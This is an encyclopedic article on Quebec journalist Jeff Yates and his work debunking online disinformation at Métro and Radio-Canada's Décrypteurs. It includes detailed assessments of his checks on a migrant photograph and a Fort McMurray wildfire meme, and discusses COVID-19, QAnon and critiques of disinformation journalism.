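# Jeff Yates, Quebec journalist on online disinformation: from Métro to Radio-Canada's Décrypteurs

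## Career and public profile

Jeff Yates is a Quebec journalist who covers false and misleading content on the internet. He began covering the subject in 2014, ran a debunking blog at the Montreal newspaper Métro, and later moved to Radio-Canada, the French-language arm of Canada's public broadcaster. There he helped found Décrypteurs (roughly, "decoders"), a team that checks and investigates online content. Most of his work is in French.

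Misinformation is false or inaccurate information that people share without meaning to deceive. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive or do harm. A story can be both, depending on who shares it. For example, one person may invent a story to earn advertising money, and thousands of others may share it because they believe it. Debunking means publishing evidence that a circulating claim is false.

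The looser label "fake news" causes more trouble. Sauvageau, Thibault and Trudel note in *Les fausses nouvelles, nouveaux visages, nouveaux défis* (2018), an essay collection to which Yates contributed, that the French "fausses nouvelles" combines two English ideas, mistaken reports and fabrications that imitate reports. Politicians have also used the phrase to attack the press. In an American poll of April 2018 that the book cites, 25% of respondents applied "fake news" only to stories with false facts, while 65% also applied it to how news outlets choose what to cover.

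### From Métro to Radio-Canada

Métro was for years a free daily that Montrealers picked up on their way into the subway. On its website, Yates wrote Inspecteur viral ("Viral inspector"), a blog about claims spreading on social media and by email. In March 2016 the paper made an exception and translated one post into English, *So Ezra Levant owes these seven migrant men an apology*. In it, Yates described his blog as one "where we fact-check (okay, debunk) viral crap on the internet". The post, about a news photograph of migrants, keeps this joking tone throughout but is based on ordinary reporting. A reader had sent him a chain email about the picture, and he continued to rely on readers' tips at Radio-Canada.

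Yates was still at Métro on 19 November 2016, according to *Lauréats du prix Judith-Jasmin 2016* (2016), the announcement of Quebec's main journalism prizes by the province's professional federation of journalists (FPJQ). He served on the final jury for the best interview or profile and is not on the list of winners. Radio-Canada was publishing his work by 27 March 2017, so he most likely changed employers in the four months between those dates.

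The 27 March article was an interview with Olivier Legault, one of the two Quebecers behind World News Daily Report, an English-language site of invented stories. The pair had first become known for the Journal de Mourréal, a parody of a Montreal tabloid. In Yates's view, the parody made local readers laugh, but World News Daily Report had no humour or satire and was pure disinformation. According to the American outlet BuzzFeed, the site produced five of the 50 most popular false stories on Facebook in 2016. One of them, which claimed that the Islamic State had told Muslims to vote for Hillary Clinton, drew 522,912 interactions.

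### The 2018 chapter on Quebec

Yates developed that reporting into a chapter, "L'écosystème des fake news : état des lieux au Québec" (the fake news ecosystem, a survey of Quebec), for the book that Sauvageau and colleagues edited. The book grew out of a seminar at the Université de Montréal in October 2017 and came out in the third quarter of 2018. Between the seminar and publication, Quebecers publicly debated whether the province had a fake news problem. In March 2018 the finance minister, Carlos Leitão, complained of fake news about Montreal's light-rail project, and two editorial writers at La Presse replied the next day that there was no fake news in Quebec.

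Yates described Quebec as isolated from the worldwide fake news industry because its population is too small to interest the big producers. In what he called a curious irony, two of the world's largest sources of disinformation operated from the province: World News Daily Report, and the site that publishes in French as Mondialisation.ca and in English as Globalresearch.ca. Both wrote almost entirely for people elsewhere, and he observed that they would probably not have done so well with articles meant only for Quebecers.

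Some of the disinformation that reached Quebecers came from abroad. Yates pointed to Dreuz.info, which he described as a far-right blog hostile to immigration and Islam, and to Sante-nutrition.org, which promoted alternative medicine and distrust of vaccines. Quebecers shared articles from both sites.

Other stories were home-grown and kept circulating after they had been corrected. In a made-up story from January 2015, the mayor of Dorval, a Montreal suburb, refused to take pork off a school canteen's menu. Métro and Radio-Canada both refuted it at the time, but years later readers were still writing to Yates to warn him that it was going round again, and the most recent copy he had found dated from November 2017. Yates also described a case involving a professional newsroom. The television network TVA reported that women had been banned from a mosque construction site in Montreal, then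 withdrew the report and apologised. Yates wrote that three months later it was still on the Facebook page of Pegida Québec, the local offshoot of a German anti-Islam movement.

The last part of the chapter covers local "influencers", the bloggers and Facebook pages that spread dubious material about government and immigration. Two of the bloggers had 27,000 and 36,000 followers. The page Anti-média had 66,000 and Québécois debout contre l'islam radical ("Quebecers standing up against radical Islam") had 33,000, but most such pages had fewer than 10,000. The province's large news outlets had several hundred thousand each, while Radio-Canada's fact-checker had about 3,300.

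Yates warned against judging influence by follower counts alone. He thought Quebec's conspiracy theorists mostly repeated theories from elsewhere, probably the United States or France. Even if the big foreign producers ignored the province, local activists brought in the same ideas, with much the same effect.

The chapter is specific and useful on who was publishing what. It is weaker on effects, since a follower count doesn't show how many people read a post, let alone believed it. Research at the time was divided on that question. Sauvageau and colleagues cite work that found that false news sites had marginal reach, and an argument by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan that the sites' power to persuade is probably negligible, while cautioning that such research had only begun.

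Yates later qualified the idea of isolation. In *Facing the information apocalypse*, an essay for a BBC series, Yates (2021) explained that because English is the common language of the internet, somebody has to translate a falsehood before it can spread in French, which takes time and effort. During the pandemic, he wrote, this friction disappeared. Translations appeared almost at once thanks to Google Translate, and people could share a foreign video without understanding it as long as someone had added a French caption. By then, he was also describing Quebec as a major international hub for false narratives.

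### Arguments in interviews

In February 2019 Yates was a guest on the Canadian media podcast Canadaland. The episode, *Quebec's Fake News Problem*, guest-hosted by Brigitte Noël, started from the premise that English-language media had whole organisations and departments for debunking, while in Quebec one man did much of the work. Yates talked about the difficulty of fighting false stories in French and argued that it was time to remove the stigma of having shared one.

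The argument for that second point depends on the difference between misinformation and disinformation. If most people who share a false story believe it, ridicule punishes the wrong people and gives them a reason to defend the story or keep quiet about it. Ridicule also makes work harder for a fact-checker who depends on tips, because people who expect mockery will not write in to ask whether something is true. But embarrassment is one of the few things that makes people pause before they share, and gentleness does not stop people who knowingly post false stories.

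Yates also appeared on Entretiens journalistiques, a podcast of the Quebec web magazine Pieuvre.ca, in an undated episode that introduced him as a specialist columnist at Radio-Canada. He discussed journalistic credibility and the importance of media education, which teaches people to judge what they read and watch. Credibility was a problem for Canadian newsrooms in those years. In a 2018 Reuters Institute survey that Sauvageau and colleagues report, 60% of Canadian respondents worried about telling true from false in online news, and 55% were very or extremely concerned about poor journalism, such as factual errors and misleading headlines. The two worries are hard to separate in cases like the TVA mosque story, where a newsroom made an error that an activist page kept circulating.

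Radio-Canada's digital formats team has since drawn on Décrypteurs material for an interactive lesson that teaches people to recognise false news, which Ludomag describes in *Comment combattre la désinformation*. Alexis De Lancer, who hosts the television programme, guides users through the lesson as a virtual conversation partner.

### Décrypteurs

The one-man arrangement that Canadaland described ended before the year was out. CBC/Radio-Canada, the parent corporation, set up what it called disinformation units in its English and French news services. Cartt.ca, a trade publication on Canadian broadcasting and telecoms, reported the plan when the corporation joined the Trusted News Charter, an alliance of news organisations and technology companies. The units were to draw on the corporation's technology, politics and investigative teams. The French unit, Les Décrypteurs, would have a weekly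 television programme during the federal election campaign.

That programme first aired on 27 September 2019, less than four weeks before the vote, according to Mewayz's *Décrypteurs*, an entry in an online television guide. The team probably formed earlier that year, after the Canadaland interview, but its exact starting date is uncertain. In 2021, the BBC introduced Yates as one of the team's founding members.

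The programme runs on ICI RDI, Radio-Canada's all-news channel and the French counterpart of CBC News Network. Each episode has about 22 minutes of material and fills a half-hour slot. Plex, another viewing guide, lists 183 episodes over the first six seasons, and Mewayz lists 207 over seven. Plex credits De Lancer, Yates and Bouchra Ouatik as hosts and also lists Marie-Pier Élie. J-Source, a Canadian publication about journalism, interviewed another colleague, Décrypteurs reporter Nicholas De Rosa, for a podcast on fact-checking.

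Décrypteurs produces web articles as well as a television programme. Yates wrote that in 2021 two journalists worked full-time on the articles, and a larger but still "bare bones" team made the programme. The team also had a Facebook group and an inbox for readers' questions, which flooded in during the first months of the pandemic.

Yates explained that the team, which is too small to cover every claim, chooses based on how widely a claim has spread and how much harm it could do. The team might debunk a harmless doctored picture of the Curiosity rover on Mars if enormous numbers of people had seen it. It might also write about a fake COVID-19 cure with a small audience, to stop it early. It doesn't hesitate to cover claims that are both viral and dangerous.

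Because many people never read past the headline, Décrypteurs puts the verdict in the title, in the form "No, such and such is not true". It also stamps "FALSE" on the images so that nobody can reuse them to spread the claim. Yates advised other journalists to expose manipulators' techniques, such as gaming a platform's algorithm, without giving the manipulators an outlet for more lies. He also told them to expect abuse and to ask colleagues for help when it came.

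These precautions partly address an old objection to debunking. Tommaso Venturini, a media researcher with a chapter in the 2018 book, argued there that denouncing false news can spread it further. His example was a rumour from the 2017 French presidential election that Emmanuel Macron was gay and had the backing of a gay lobby. Dozens of sites and social media accounts relayed it, and the great majority labelled it fake. A team that waits until a claim is viral adds little to its reach. Debunking a dangerous but obscure claim early is riskier, because many readers may first hear of the claim from the debunking. The team then has to bet that a clear "no" in the headline will do more good than the extra attention does harm.

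Yates maintained in the same essay that Décrypteurs was the only team at a major Canadian news outlet devoted entirely to online misinformation and disinformation. This seems inconsistent with Canadaland's description, two years earlier, of well-staffed English-language debunking, unless one counts American and British organisations. His claim is plausible given J-Source's reporting that Canadian media were reluctant to pay for dedicated units outside election periods. J-Source mentioned a special CBC team for the 2019 federal election and CTV's Truth Tracker in 2021. One of its interviewees added that debunking alone cannot close the gap, because disinformation spreads through networks that need longer investigations.

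Yates's beat has since widened to include artificial intelligence. J-Source lists under his name an article on AI, disinformation and the many elections of 2024. The most recent dated record linking him to Décrypteurs is a Mewayz entry that names him in the cast and dates the latest episode to 7 March 2026. Such cast lists cover a programme's whole run, so he may have left the team before then, and his position in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

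## Two viral claims about migrants and refugees checked at Métro

Métro made an exception for English-speaking readers and translated at least two of Yates's posts. One was on the migrants' photograph, and another, about two months later, was on a comparison between Syrian refugees and the victims of a wildfire in Alberta. Yates opened both with the same greeting, saying that he and the reader had probably never met. This was likely true, since both claims were circulating in English among people with little reason to read a French-language paper from Montreal.

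Yates checked the photograph with someone who had been there. He checked the wildfire claim quickly, using a funding rule and a newspaper's estimate, and his forecast of what Ottawa would pay turned out to be far too high.

### The photograph from the Serbian border

Ezra Levant, a right-wing Canadian columnist, founded the conservative website The Rebel in 2015. By 7 February 2016, he had tweeted a news photograph of migrants on a road in Europe, in which a barefoot woman with children walks near a group of men. He wrote of "seven young, healthy, well-shod Muslim migrant men". Yates thought Levant clearly meant that Muslim migrants are bad because they don't help women with children.

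Levant said he had never had 2,000 retweets before. The American conservative outlet TheBlaze (2016) covered the tweet's success in an article, *The Tweet About Migrants that Had a Conservative Journalist Say*, and linked that success to anger over reports that migrant men had sexually assaulted women in Cologne and elsewhere on New Year's Eve. The French chain email that a reader sent to Yates went further than Levant had. Its author presented the photograph as proof that women are slaves in Muslim culture and concluded that Muslim migrants could never conform to Canadian values.

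Yates started with the caption. Serbian photographer Darko Vojinovic took the picture for the Associated Press (AP) on 19 October 2015 near the Serbian village of Berkasovo, close to the Croatian border. The caption describes thousands of migrants stuck in fog and cold after Hungary closed its border with Croatia, which left them a much slower route through Slovenia. Yates pointed out that the caption contains nothing about the migrants' religion, whether the people in the picture knew each other, or whether the men had deliberately refused to help.

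He then looked for a witness. He reasoned that finding the woman would be next to impossible, so he tried the photographer. After a few days and a few emails, AP forwarded a reply from Vojinovic, and Yates included an image of it in the post. The image file is labelled 10 March 2016, so the post dates from about then, a month or more after the tweet.

According to Yates's summary of the email, the men probably didn't know the woman and possibly didn't speak her language. They passed her on the way to a checkpoint and didn't offer to help with the children. Vojinovic added that in such hard conditions, migrants from different countries tend to keep apart and mind their own business.

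Yates also tried what he called "a little experiment". He asked a Métro photographer to take a picture if, during her normal day, she saw Montrealers not helping a woman carrying children. She sent one within an hour. Yates captioned it in Levant's style, describing "Three healthy Montrealers in a subway station" ignoring a woman with a baby and a shopping bag. His point was that viewers assume the people in the Montreal picture are strangers to each other, whereas viewers of the Serbian picture had assumed that migrants are a single people who all know each other.

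Yates concluded that Levant had relied on "uninformed assumptions" and that the photograph showed nothing sinister except people fleeing for their lives. The demand for an apology appears only in the headline. It was presumably made because Levant had held seven men up to contempt in front of a large audience without finding out who they were or whether they had anything to do with the woman.

This evidence weakens the claim but doesn't fully settle it. Levant was right that the men walked past and didn't help, as the photographer confirmed. Vojinovic offered an ordinary explanation, but qualified it with "probably" and "possibly". Only the men or the woman could establish that they were strangers. Still, Levant was making the accusation, and he had offered no evidence beyond the picture. The chain email's claim is easier to reject, because one photograph cannot show how Muslims in general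 treat women, whoever the people in it were.

Yates's objection that the caption doesn't identify anyone as Muslim is one of his weaker points. The woman is wearing a hijab, as TheBlaze noted, so the assumption was reasonable at least in her case. The subway picture shows well how a caption can turn a dull scene into an accusation. But it is poor evidence about behaviour, because the photographer was looking for exactly that scene, and because a barefoot mother on a road in October needs help more than a woman with a shopping bag does.

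Yates also missed some useful reporting. He presented the caption as the only information available, but AP had published a story with the photograph, and TheBlaze had quoted from it in February. Thousands of people had been waiting for two days when Croatia opened the border without announcement. "When the borders opened, everybody rushed", said Melita Sunjic, a spokeswoman for the UN refugee agency. AP's reporters also saw dozens of people crossing in sandals or slippers, without socks, while carrying children. This reporting supports Yates's reading better than the subway picture does. In a crowd hurrying towards a checkpoint, people would easily end up walking beside strangers, and the woman was far from the only parent without proper shoes.

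### The Fort McMurray meme

In early May 2016, a wildfire forced more than 80,000 people out of Fort McMurray and the surrounding region in northern Alberta and destroyed about 2,400 homes and businesses. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau promised that the federal government would match every dollar individuals gave to the Canadian Red Cross for the relief effort that month, with no cap.

People on Facebook were soon comparing this promise with the government's spending on Syrian refugees. By 6 May, an anonymous blog post, *Evacuee vs Refugee?* (2016), was pleading with them to stop. One meme making the comparison had been shared almost 19,000 times in 24 hours when Yates addressed it in *No, the federal government is not spending more on Syrian refugees*. His post is undated, but it refers to a newspaper article written "on Tuesday, before the fire spiraled out of control", which suggests the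 first days of May. A personal blog, *Give your head a shake* (2016), had reposted its opening by 30 May.

Yates didn't repeat the meme's figures in his text. Global News' *How true is it?*, which checks what appears to be the same meme, lists them as $1.6 billion for Syrian refugees and only matched donations for Fort McMurray. The meme had been shared more than 30,000 times by then.

Six months earlier, Mehler Paperny (2015) had dealt with a similar message in *No, Canada doesn't spend more on refugees than on retirees*. She explained that some government-assisted refugees got a monthly amount in their first year, about $800 for a single person, and a one-time allowance of about $900 to set up a home.

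Yates based his answer on the Disaster Financial Assistance Arrangements, the programme through which Ottawa shares the cost of large disasters with the provinces. As he explained it, Ottawa pays half of the costs above $3 per resident and 90% of those above $15. Alberta had 4.1 million people, so the 90% share would begin at about $62 million. Trudeau's government therefore couldn't just match donations, even if it wanted to. "That would be illegal", Yates wrote, although he cited only the arrangements and no statute.

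Yates simplified the scale slightly. Alberta WaterPortal's *Federal financial response to extreme weather events* includes a 75% band between the other two, with thresholds a few cents higher. Leaving it out makes Ottawa's share about $7 million too small. That amount is trivial in a disaster of this size, and the error works against Yates's argument.

Yates wrote that Ottawa had paid $1.4 billion after Alberta's 2013 floods, and that the National Post put the relief costs for Fort McMurray at twice that or more. He concluded that the federal government would probably have to pay "several BILLIONS (with an S)". On that basis he called the meme "a very dishonest attempt at propaganda" and "absolute nonsense".

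The actual payments were much smaller. The Government of Canada's *Breakdown of Disaster Financial Assistance Arrangements payments for the 2016 Fort McMurray wildfires* (2026) lists an advance of $307 million in June 2016 and a final payment of $78.4 million in January 2026, totalling $385.4 million. Under the sliding scale, that total implies eligible costs of roughly $460 million. Yates had expected costs "many orders of magnitude higher" than $62 million, and the implied costs are about seven times that figure.

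Insurance probably explains much of the gap. Yates applied the federal share to an estimate of all relief costs, but the arrangements cover only eligible costs. Global News reported that for households, small businesses and farms, this means losses they could not have insured. Ordinary home insurance covers fire, but few Canadian households had flood cover in 2013, so the floods were a poor guide. The programme's past payments were another reason for caution. Public Safety Canada's *2016-2017 Evaluation of the Disaster Financial Assistance Arrangements* puts their total since 1970 at just over $4.1 billion, so several billion for one fire would have nearly matched 46 years of payments. Global News made a similar mistake, expecting a bill above $1.4 billion even though it warned that it was too early to estimate the final cost.

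Yates gave no figure for spending on the refugees, although one was available. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada in the World* (2016), a chapter of that year's budget, Ottawa had committed $678 million over six years to resettle 25,000 Syrians and proposed another $245 million over five years for 10,000 more. CTV News reported that the programme could cost close to $1 billion, which is well above what Ottawa eventually paid Alberta for the fire but well short of the meme's $1.6 billion. Either the meme's maker had counted something besides resettlement or the number was wrong.

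Refugee spending was also below budget. According to final figures from the Government of Canada (2016), spending in the first year, 2015–16, was $384.7 million, almost exactly what Alberta received for the fire. That included $147.3 million in other humanitarian assistance. By the time of the 2018–19 plan, the Government of Canada's *Horizontal initiatives* page listed $539.1 million spent out of $959.9 million allocated.

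A fair comparison has to include more than the disaster payments for Fort McMurray. The Canadian Red Cross' *2016 Alberta Fires Update* (2026) lists $107 million from the federal government, and the Government of Canada's *Minister Olszewski announces disaster recovery funding for the 2016 Fort McMurray wildfires* (2026) lists more than $10 million in regional development money over ten years. With the disaster payments, the total is a little over $500 million, somewhat less than the refugee programme had already cost by 2018. This total leaves out the military aircraft that Ottawa sent and the employment insurance it paid to evacuees, so the Fort McMurray spending could still be larger.

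The meme was still false. Besides matching donations, Ottawa advanced $307 million to Alberta the month after the fire broke out. The comparison failed because it set the cost of a programme lasting several years against the government's first promise, made while the town was still burning. Yates needed only the cost-sharing rule to show this. But his headline also made a claim about which of the two would cost more, and the later figures don't support it. He also had no evidence for the word "dishonest", since he didn't identify who had made the meme or what that person believed.

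### Tone and reach

Métro filed the blog under "opinions" in its web address, and it read like opinion writing. Yates wrote in the first person, argued with his subjects and made jokes in brackets. He ended the Levant post with "[Mic drop]" and told his new English readers that they should do it again sometime. He also showed readers how he worked, explaining in the Levant post whom he had tried to contact and how long it took. He remarked there that journalism requires "a lot more effort than making a story up and tweeting about it".

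Yates's jokes turned dry material such as a cost-sharing formula into short, lively posts. They also left little doubt about which side he was on. He called Levant "notorious" in the first lines of one post, and in the other he called the meme "crap" before describing it. A reader who had just shared the meme in good faith might have stopped there. In 2019, when he was at Radio-Canada, Yates told Canadaland that sharing a bogus story should carry less stigma, a gentler approach than he had taken in the Fort McMurray post. He is kinder to ordinary readers in the Levant post, where he mostly mocks a professional commentator. He asks men how often they stop to help unknown women with their children, and mothers how often they ask strangers to carry theirs.

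A reader's email prompted the first check, and the number of shares seems to have prompted the second. Yates checked the meme while it was still spreading fast, so he had to rely on a cost estimate made before the worst of the fire. He waited for a witness before publishing on the photograph, and that conclusion has held up better. But by then the tweet was at least a month old, and many of the people who had shared it had presumably lost interest.

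Even a prompt correction may miss the people who saw the original. Facebook users could share the meme without seeing Métro's website, and translating the post helped only those who found it. Mehler Paperny wrote that the message about refugees and retirees was still circulating years after it was first debunked. The number of people who read either of Yates's posts is unknown, and there is no known reply or apology from Levant. The Fort McMurray post carries no correction of the cost forecast, which nobody could have checked against a final figure until 2026. TheBlaze's article on the tweet was still online in 2026 and did not include the photographer's account.

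## COVID-19 and QAnon at Décrypteurs

Before the pandemic, the Décrypteurs team received between one and seven emails a day, Yates said in *Could a dedicated disinformation beat help address the infodemic in Canada?*, a J-Source article from a 2021 reporting fellowship. ("Infodemic" is the World Health Organization's word for an excess of information, some of it false, during an outbreak.) In mid-March 2020, the number rose to about 100 a day, and three people had to deal with them. The team could no longer spend days on a check prompted by a single reader's email, as was possible at Métro.

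### The inbox in 2020

Between 1 March and 31 August 2020, 4,077 people sent the team 5,230 emails, an average of about 28 a day, so the figure of 100 a day must describe the peak. Even the average was about four times what the team used to get on its busiest days. At least 2,900 of these people wrote only once, so a few persistent correspondents don't account for the volume.

The emails eased off in the summer and "came back with a vengeance" in September, when Quebec announced another lockdown. Later surges tended to follow the waves of the disease, though none matched the first three months.

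Yates and his colleagues responded with a triage system they called "worst first". They got up early to sort the overnight emails, then ranked the claims by the team's usual two tests, reach and potential harm. Those tests had determined which claims deserved an article before the pandemic, but now the team also had to consider how many articles three people could produce. Many readers who wrote in about a minor rumour presumably never saw an article about it.

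The team's Facebook group had about 10,000 members before the pandemic. It tripled in size within months and had 52,000 members by the time of the J-Source article, approaching the number of followers Yates had found in 2018 for the largest Quebec activist page he listed.

A bigger audience also brought so many toxic and false comments to the team's posts that the team turned comments off. This stopped people from using the comments under a correction to spread the false claim. It also removed a public place to ask questions, and anyone who already suspected Radio-Canada of silencing critics could cite the decision as proof.

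During the first wave, some people sent death threats. The team informed newsroom security and called the police four times, which Yates said he had never had to do before the pandemic. "I think all of us were kind of scarred by it", he told J-Source. In May 2020 he published a piece titled "Allez donc tous boire un grand verre d'eau de javel" ("Go and drink a big glass of bleach, all of you") on the website of the journalists' federation, the FPJQ.

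In *La collision des récits*, a book about journalism and disinformation, the Quebec sociologist Philippe de Grosbois (2022) cites that piece and argues that the hate mail proves the programme is useful. But the hate mail shows only that the team's work reached people who hated it. Similarly, the email counts show how many people wanted something checked or explained, not whether the answers changed what anyone believed or shared.

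### QAnon and the families of believers

Some people emailed to say that QAnon was ruining their family, or to ask what to do about a relative who had come to believe in conspiracy theories, rather than to have a claim checked. Yates called these messages "heartbreaking".

The Mapping Militants Project's *QAnon* (2022), a university research profile, dates the start of QAnon in the United States to 28 October 2017. An anonymous user called Q posted messages on the online forum 4chan, and followers built a belief system around them. Its central idea is that an elite clique involved in satanism and paedophilia secretly controls governments. Some followers turned to violence. In June 2018 a man attempted an attack near the Hoover Dam in Nevada, and his confession letter referred to the conspiracy.

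The pandemic helped QAnon grow in Canada. Amarnath Amarasingam, who studies extremism at Queen's University in Ontario, said in meadowlakeNOW's *Canada not immune to QAnon as pandemic fuels conspiracy theories, experts say* (December 2020) that QAnon's reach had increased as its beliefs mixed with false claims about the virus. He also found it hard to tell where QAnon begins and ends.

That vagueness makes support for it hard to measure. In April 2020, Yates reported on a Université de Sherbrooke survey in which about one Canadian in ten believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19. By October, one in four respondents to a poll by the firm CROP agreed "totally" or "partly" with QAnon's ideas. The CROP figure probably overstates the number of committed followers, because a person who thinks that elites have too much influence could "partly" agree without believing anything about satanists.

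Yates wrote an article, probably in 2020, that explained QAnon's belief system to the family and friends of believers. He told J-Source that readers wrote to him to say they finally understood what was happening to their relatives.

This work differs from debunking because it is for people who don't need to be told that the claims are false. A woman whose brother talks about a satanic cabal needs to know what he means by the words he uses, why the parts of the story fit together for him, and why her objections don't persuade him. Debunking one claim would also leave most of a belief like Karen Andrey's intact. Andrey, a former believer who lives in Switzerland, told Pieuvre.ca that she first took an interest in such stories after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then consulted more and more dubious sources until she was, in her words, a truly militant conspiracy theorist.

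Explaining QAnon risks promoting it. De Grosbois criticises the Montreal newspaper Le Devoir for two long articles in September 2020 that presented Alexis Cossette-Trudel, the best-known QAnon figure in Quebec, as a "man in revolt" with an extraordinary life story. An article for relatives of believers is safer because its readers have already encountered the conspiracy theory at home, and it can explain the beliefs without making anyone who spreads them look interesting.

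The messages Yates received are encouraging but weak evidence, because people who found the article useless had little reason to write, and understanding a relative does not necessarily change his mind. Lauren Salim, who led a Canadian coalition against online disinformation, argued in J-Source that such reporting can reach believers indirectly, through relatives who bring it up gently over time. Sabina Vohra-Miller, a pharmacologist who runs a health education page, described a case that fits this idea, in which a pregnant person who had already spoken to a physician decided to get vaccinated only after talking with her for 45 minutes. However, doubting a vaccine is very different from believing in QAnon, and few relatives know the science as well as Vohra-Miller did.

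### Scale, platforms and laws

One of the public arguments Yates drew from this period was that Quebec has a partly separate supply of disinformation, because the province and France exchange conspiracy theories in French. De Grosbois mentions two conspiracy films that did well in 2020, the American *Plandemic* and the French *Hold-up*. Quebecers could watch *Hold-up* without waiting for a translation. Because such claims circulated in French, a fact-checker in Toronto or New York could easily miss one that was already widespread in Montreal.

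Yates also argued that Canada had too little reporting on the subject for anyone to know how big the problem was. He described a catch-22 in which editors assign few reporters because they assume the problem is smaller than in the United States, and with so few reporters looking, nobody learns whether that is true or who is making money from disinformation. He said Canadians had "a very fuzzy idea of what's circulating" and an even fuzzier one of its impact. He knew a good deal about families in Quebec but thought there was much to learn about other communities in the country.

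The argument is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence that the problem is large, since ignorance is equally compatible with a small one. J-Source reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British organisation, analysed three million messages from more than 2,400 groups, pages, accounts and channels that seemed to be run by right-wing extremists in Canada. There were few of them, about one Facebook page or group for every 235,420 Facebook users in the country, but their posts drew more than 44 million reactions on Facebook over two years. These totals don't show who was reacting or why, so we can't tell from them whether this was a fringe or a mass audience.

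Yates blamed part of this uncertainty on the platforms. "Social media gives us what they want to give", he said. The number of shares gives a rough idea of how viral a post is, but companies had little or no obligation to reveal how many people had seen it. Reporters relied on CrowdTangle, Facebook's analytics tool. The New York Times had reported that Facebook executives worried the tool's data was hurting the company's image, and researchers feared losing access to it. Décrypteurs chose what to check based on how viral and how dangerous a claim was. The team could judge the danger of a fake cure itself, but it depended on the company distributing the claim for data on the size of its audience.

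People who emailed the team or met Yates at conferences often asked why fake news isn't illegal. He answered that authoritarian governments have used most existing laws against fake news to censor speech and gag journalists. J-Source adds that Canadian policy experts objected to a federal proposal to make platforms remove illegal content within 24 hours, because a similar rule had led to excessive removals in Germany.

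De Grosbois agrees with Yates here and goes further. He calls the wish to ban false news a "police temptation" and criticises French president Emmanuel Macron's law against false news during election periods, because the state would be judging truth in a debate where it has its own interests. He is equally wary of asking platforms to police it. His examples include Sex-Ed+, an organisation that lost its Instagram account over photographs of silicone models made for sex education.

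Authoritarian governments have abused laws against false news, but this does not prove that every such law would be abused in a country with independent courts. Any ban, however, has to give someone the power to decide what is false, and official advice about the virus was itself changing in early 2020. A law requiring platforms to release figures on how far posts travel would avoid that problem and answer Yates's complaint about data without making any post illegal.

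Yates proposed more journalism as the remedy and saw the audience for Décrypteurs as proof of public demand. Others in the J-Source article supported a permanent disinformation beat. Amarasingam warned that reporters who cover a topic only occasionally get things wrong, and that their mistakes can do lasting harm when the story concerns refugees or ethnic minorities. Journalists had also unintentionally sent new followers to a conspiracy theorist's page by linking to it. These are reasons for training and continuity, which a large newsroom could provide even without a separate team.

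### Criticism of the beat

Two critics disagree that journalism needs more of this work, at least in its present form. De Grosbois names Yates and Décrypteurs repeatedly, and the programme is one of four main sources for his account of how journalists explain disinformation. The other critique, a 2023 article in the Canadian news site *The Maple*, mentions neither Yates nor the programme and is mostly about English-language outlets and their coverage of Russia.

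De Grosbois objects to what he calls the positivist approach, in which journalists treat facts as separate from the people who select and present them, and expect the public to change its views once it has the right facts. He argues that journalists who take this approach blame disinformation on social media, foreign agents and gullible readers, and so avoid asking what journalists have done to lose people's trust. He thinks they should ask why so many people no longer believe institutions, including the established media, instead of asking how anyone can believe in QAnon.

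De Grosbois quotes Yates to support this. In September 2020, Yates wrote that humanity was now "at the heart of a battle" against social networks. In a November 2019 episode, he connected France's Yellow Vest protests with a change to Facebook's algorithm that favoured groups over pages. He did not think it was a coincidence that the protests broke out six months after the change. The timing alone is weak evidence. Groups may have helped protesters to organise, but they don't explain what the protesters were angry about. De Grosbois also cites a study in which only 8% of British adults who get news online were at risk of being in an echo chamber, where they would see only views like their own.

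One of de Grosbois's examples comes from the programme itself. In an episode of 2 November 2019, the historian Laurent Turcot debunked the claim that Orson Welles's 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds*, which imitated live news reports of a Martian landing, had caused panic across the United States. Turcot saw the legend as a sign that newspapers of the time feared radio's influence. Four weeks later, the host, Alexis De Lancer, told viewers that the broadcast had been an episode of panic and "collective psychosis". For de Grosbois, this shows that a correction does little to change a belief that suits the person who holds it, though it may have been a simple lapse by the host.

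In a 2017 Radio-Canada report, Yates encouraged Ginette, a retired grandmother, to be more careful about what she shared. To his dismay, she kept sharing false stories. De Grosbois finds his manner both kindly and paternalistic. The gentler approach Yates recommended two years later on Canadaland is still paternalistic if one person remains the teacher and the other the pupil.

Yates had already made part of this criticism himself. De Grosbois acknowledges in a note that Yates wrote, in a 2018 essay for the yearbook *L'État du Québec 2019*, that false news was not a disease born on social networks. Yates added that news organisations would do better to address people's fears directly than to brush them aside and offer facts. De Grosbois finds the same understanding approach in *Convictions*, a podcast Yates made with Brigitte Noël and Simon Coutu, but thinks it rarely shows in Décrypteurs'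 coverage. The article for relatives of QAnon believers is closer to Yates's essay than to the programme de Grosbois describes.

The best reply to de Grosbois is that checking claims can be useful even if it doesn't change believers' minds. Many of the 4,077 people who wrote to Décrypteurs in those six months were asking whether something was true. Someone unsure about a supposed cure needs an answer that day, whatever has happened to trust in institutions over the past thirty years. De Grosbois accepts some of this, writing that the team's work deserves support and praising its combative stance towards threats to democracy.

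The Maple calls disinformation journalism a "racket" that has to be shut down. It counts 120 uses of "disinformation" in a database of Canadian newspapers for 2016 and 3,809 for 2022, and traces the term's popularity to the claim that Russia had won Donald Trump the American presidency. It argues that Canadian reporters then applied the same explanation at home. When truckers and their supporters occupied Ottawa in early 2022 to protest against vaccine mandates, some outlets looked for Russian involvement and showed little interest in why Canadians had joined.

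It also accuses the field of double standards. Its main example is Jane Lytvynenko, a former BuzzFeed reporter who had argued in J-Source for a disinformation beat. In March 2022 she defended Ukrainian war legends such as the "Ghost of Kyiv", a fictitious fighter pilot, as good for morale, and compared them to "white propaganda".

Little of this fits Yates, whose 2018 chapter was largely about Quebec bloggers and websites run from Quebec. He complained in J-Source that Canadians weren't looking hard enough at their own country.

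Two other charges in the article apply more directly to Décrypteurs. One is that reporting on disinformation patronises readers and drives them away. As evidence, The Maple cites Reuters Institute surveys in which the share of Canadians who trust most news fell from about 55% in 2016 to 42% in 2022. Trust did fall, but the same years included newsroom cuts and the pandemic, and the surveys don't isolate the effect of fact-checking. An April 2021 survey by Université Laval's Centre d'études sur les médias (2021) found that trust in Quebec had fallen most among younger respondents, who were also far more likely to think that the media had hardly helped them understand the pandemic. That complaint is about coverage in general, and better explanation would be one way to address it.

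The other charge is that disinformation has a negligible effect on most people's lives compared with evictions, drug poisonings or emergency room waiting times. The families who wrote to Yates would disagree, and a false cure can put someone in the emergency room. Their emails show that the need existed, but they can't show how common it was, because the 4,077 correspondents chose to write and were a tiny part of a province of more than eight million people.

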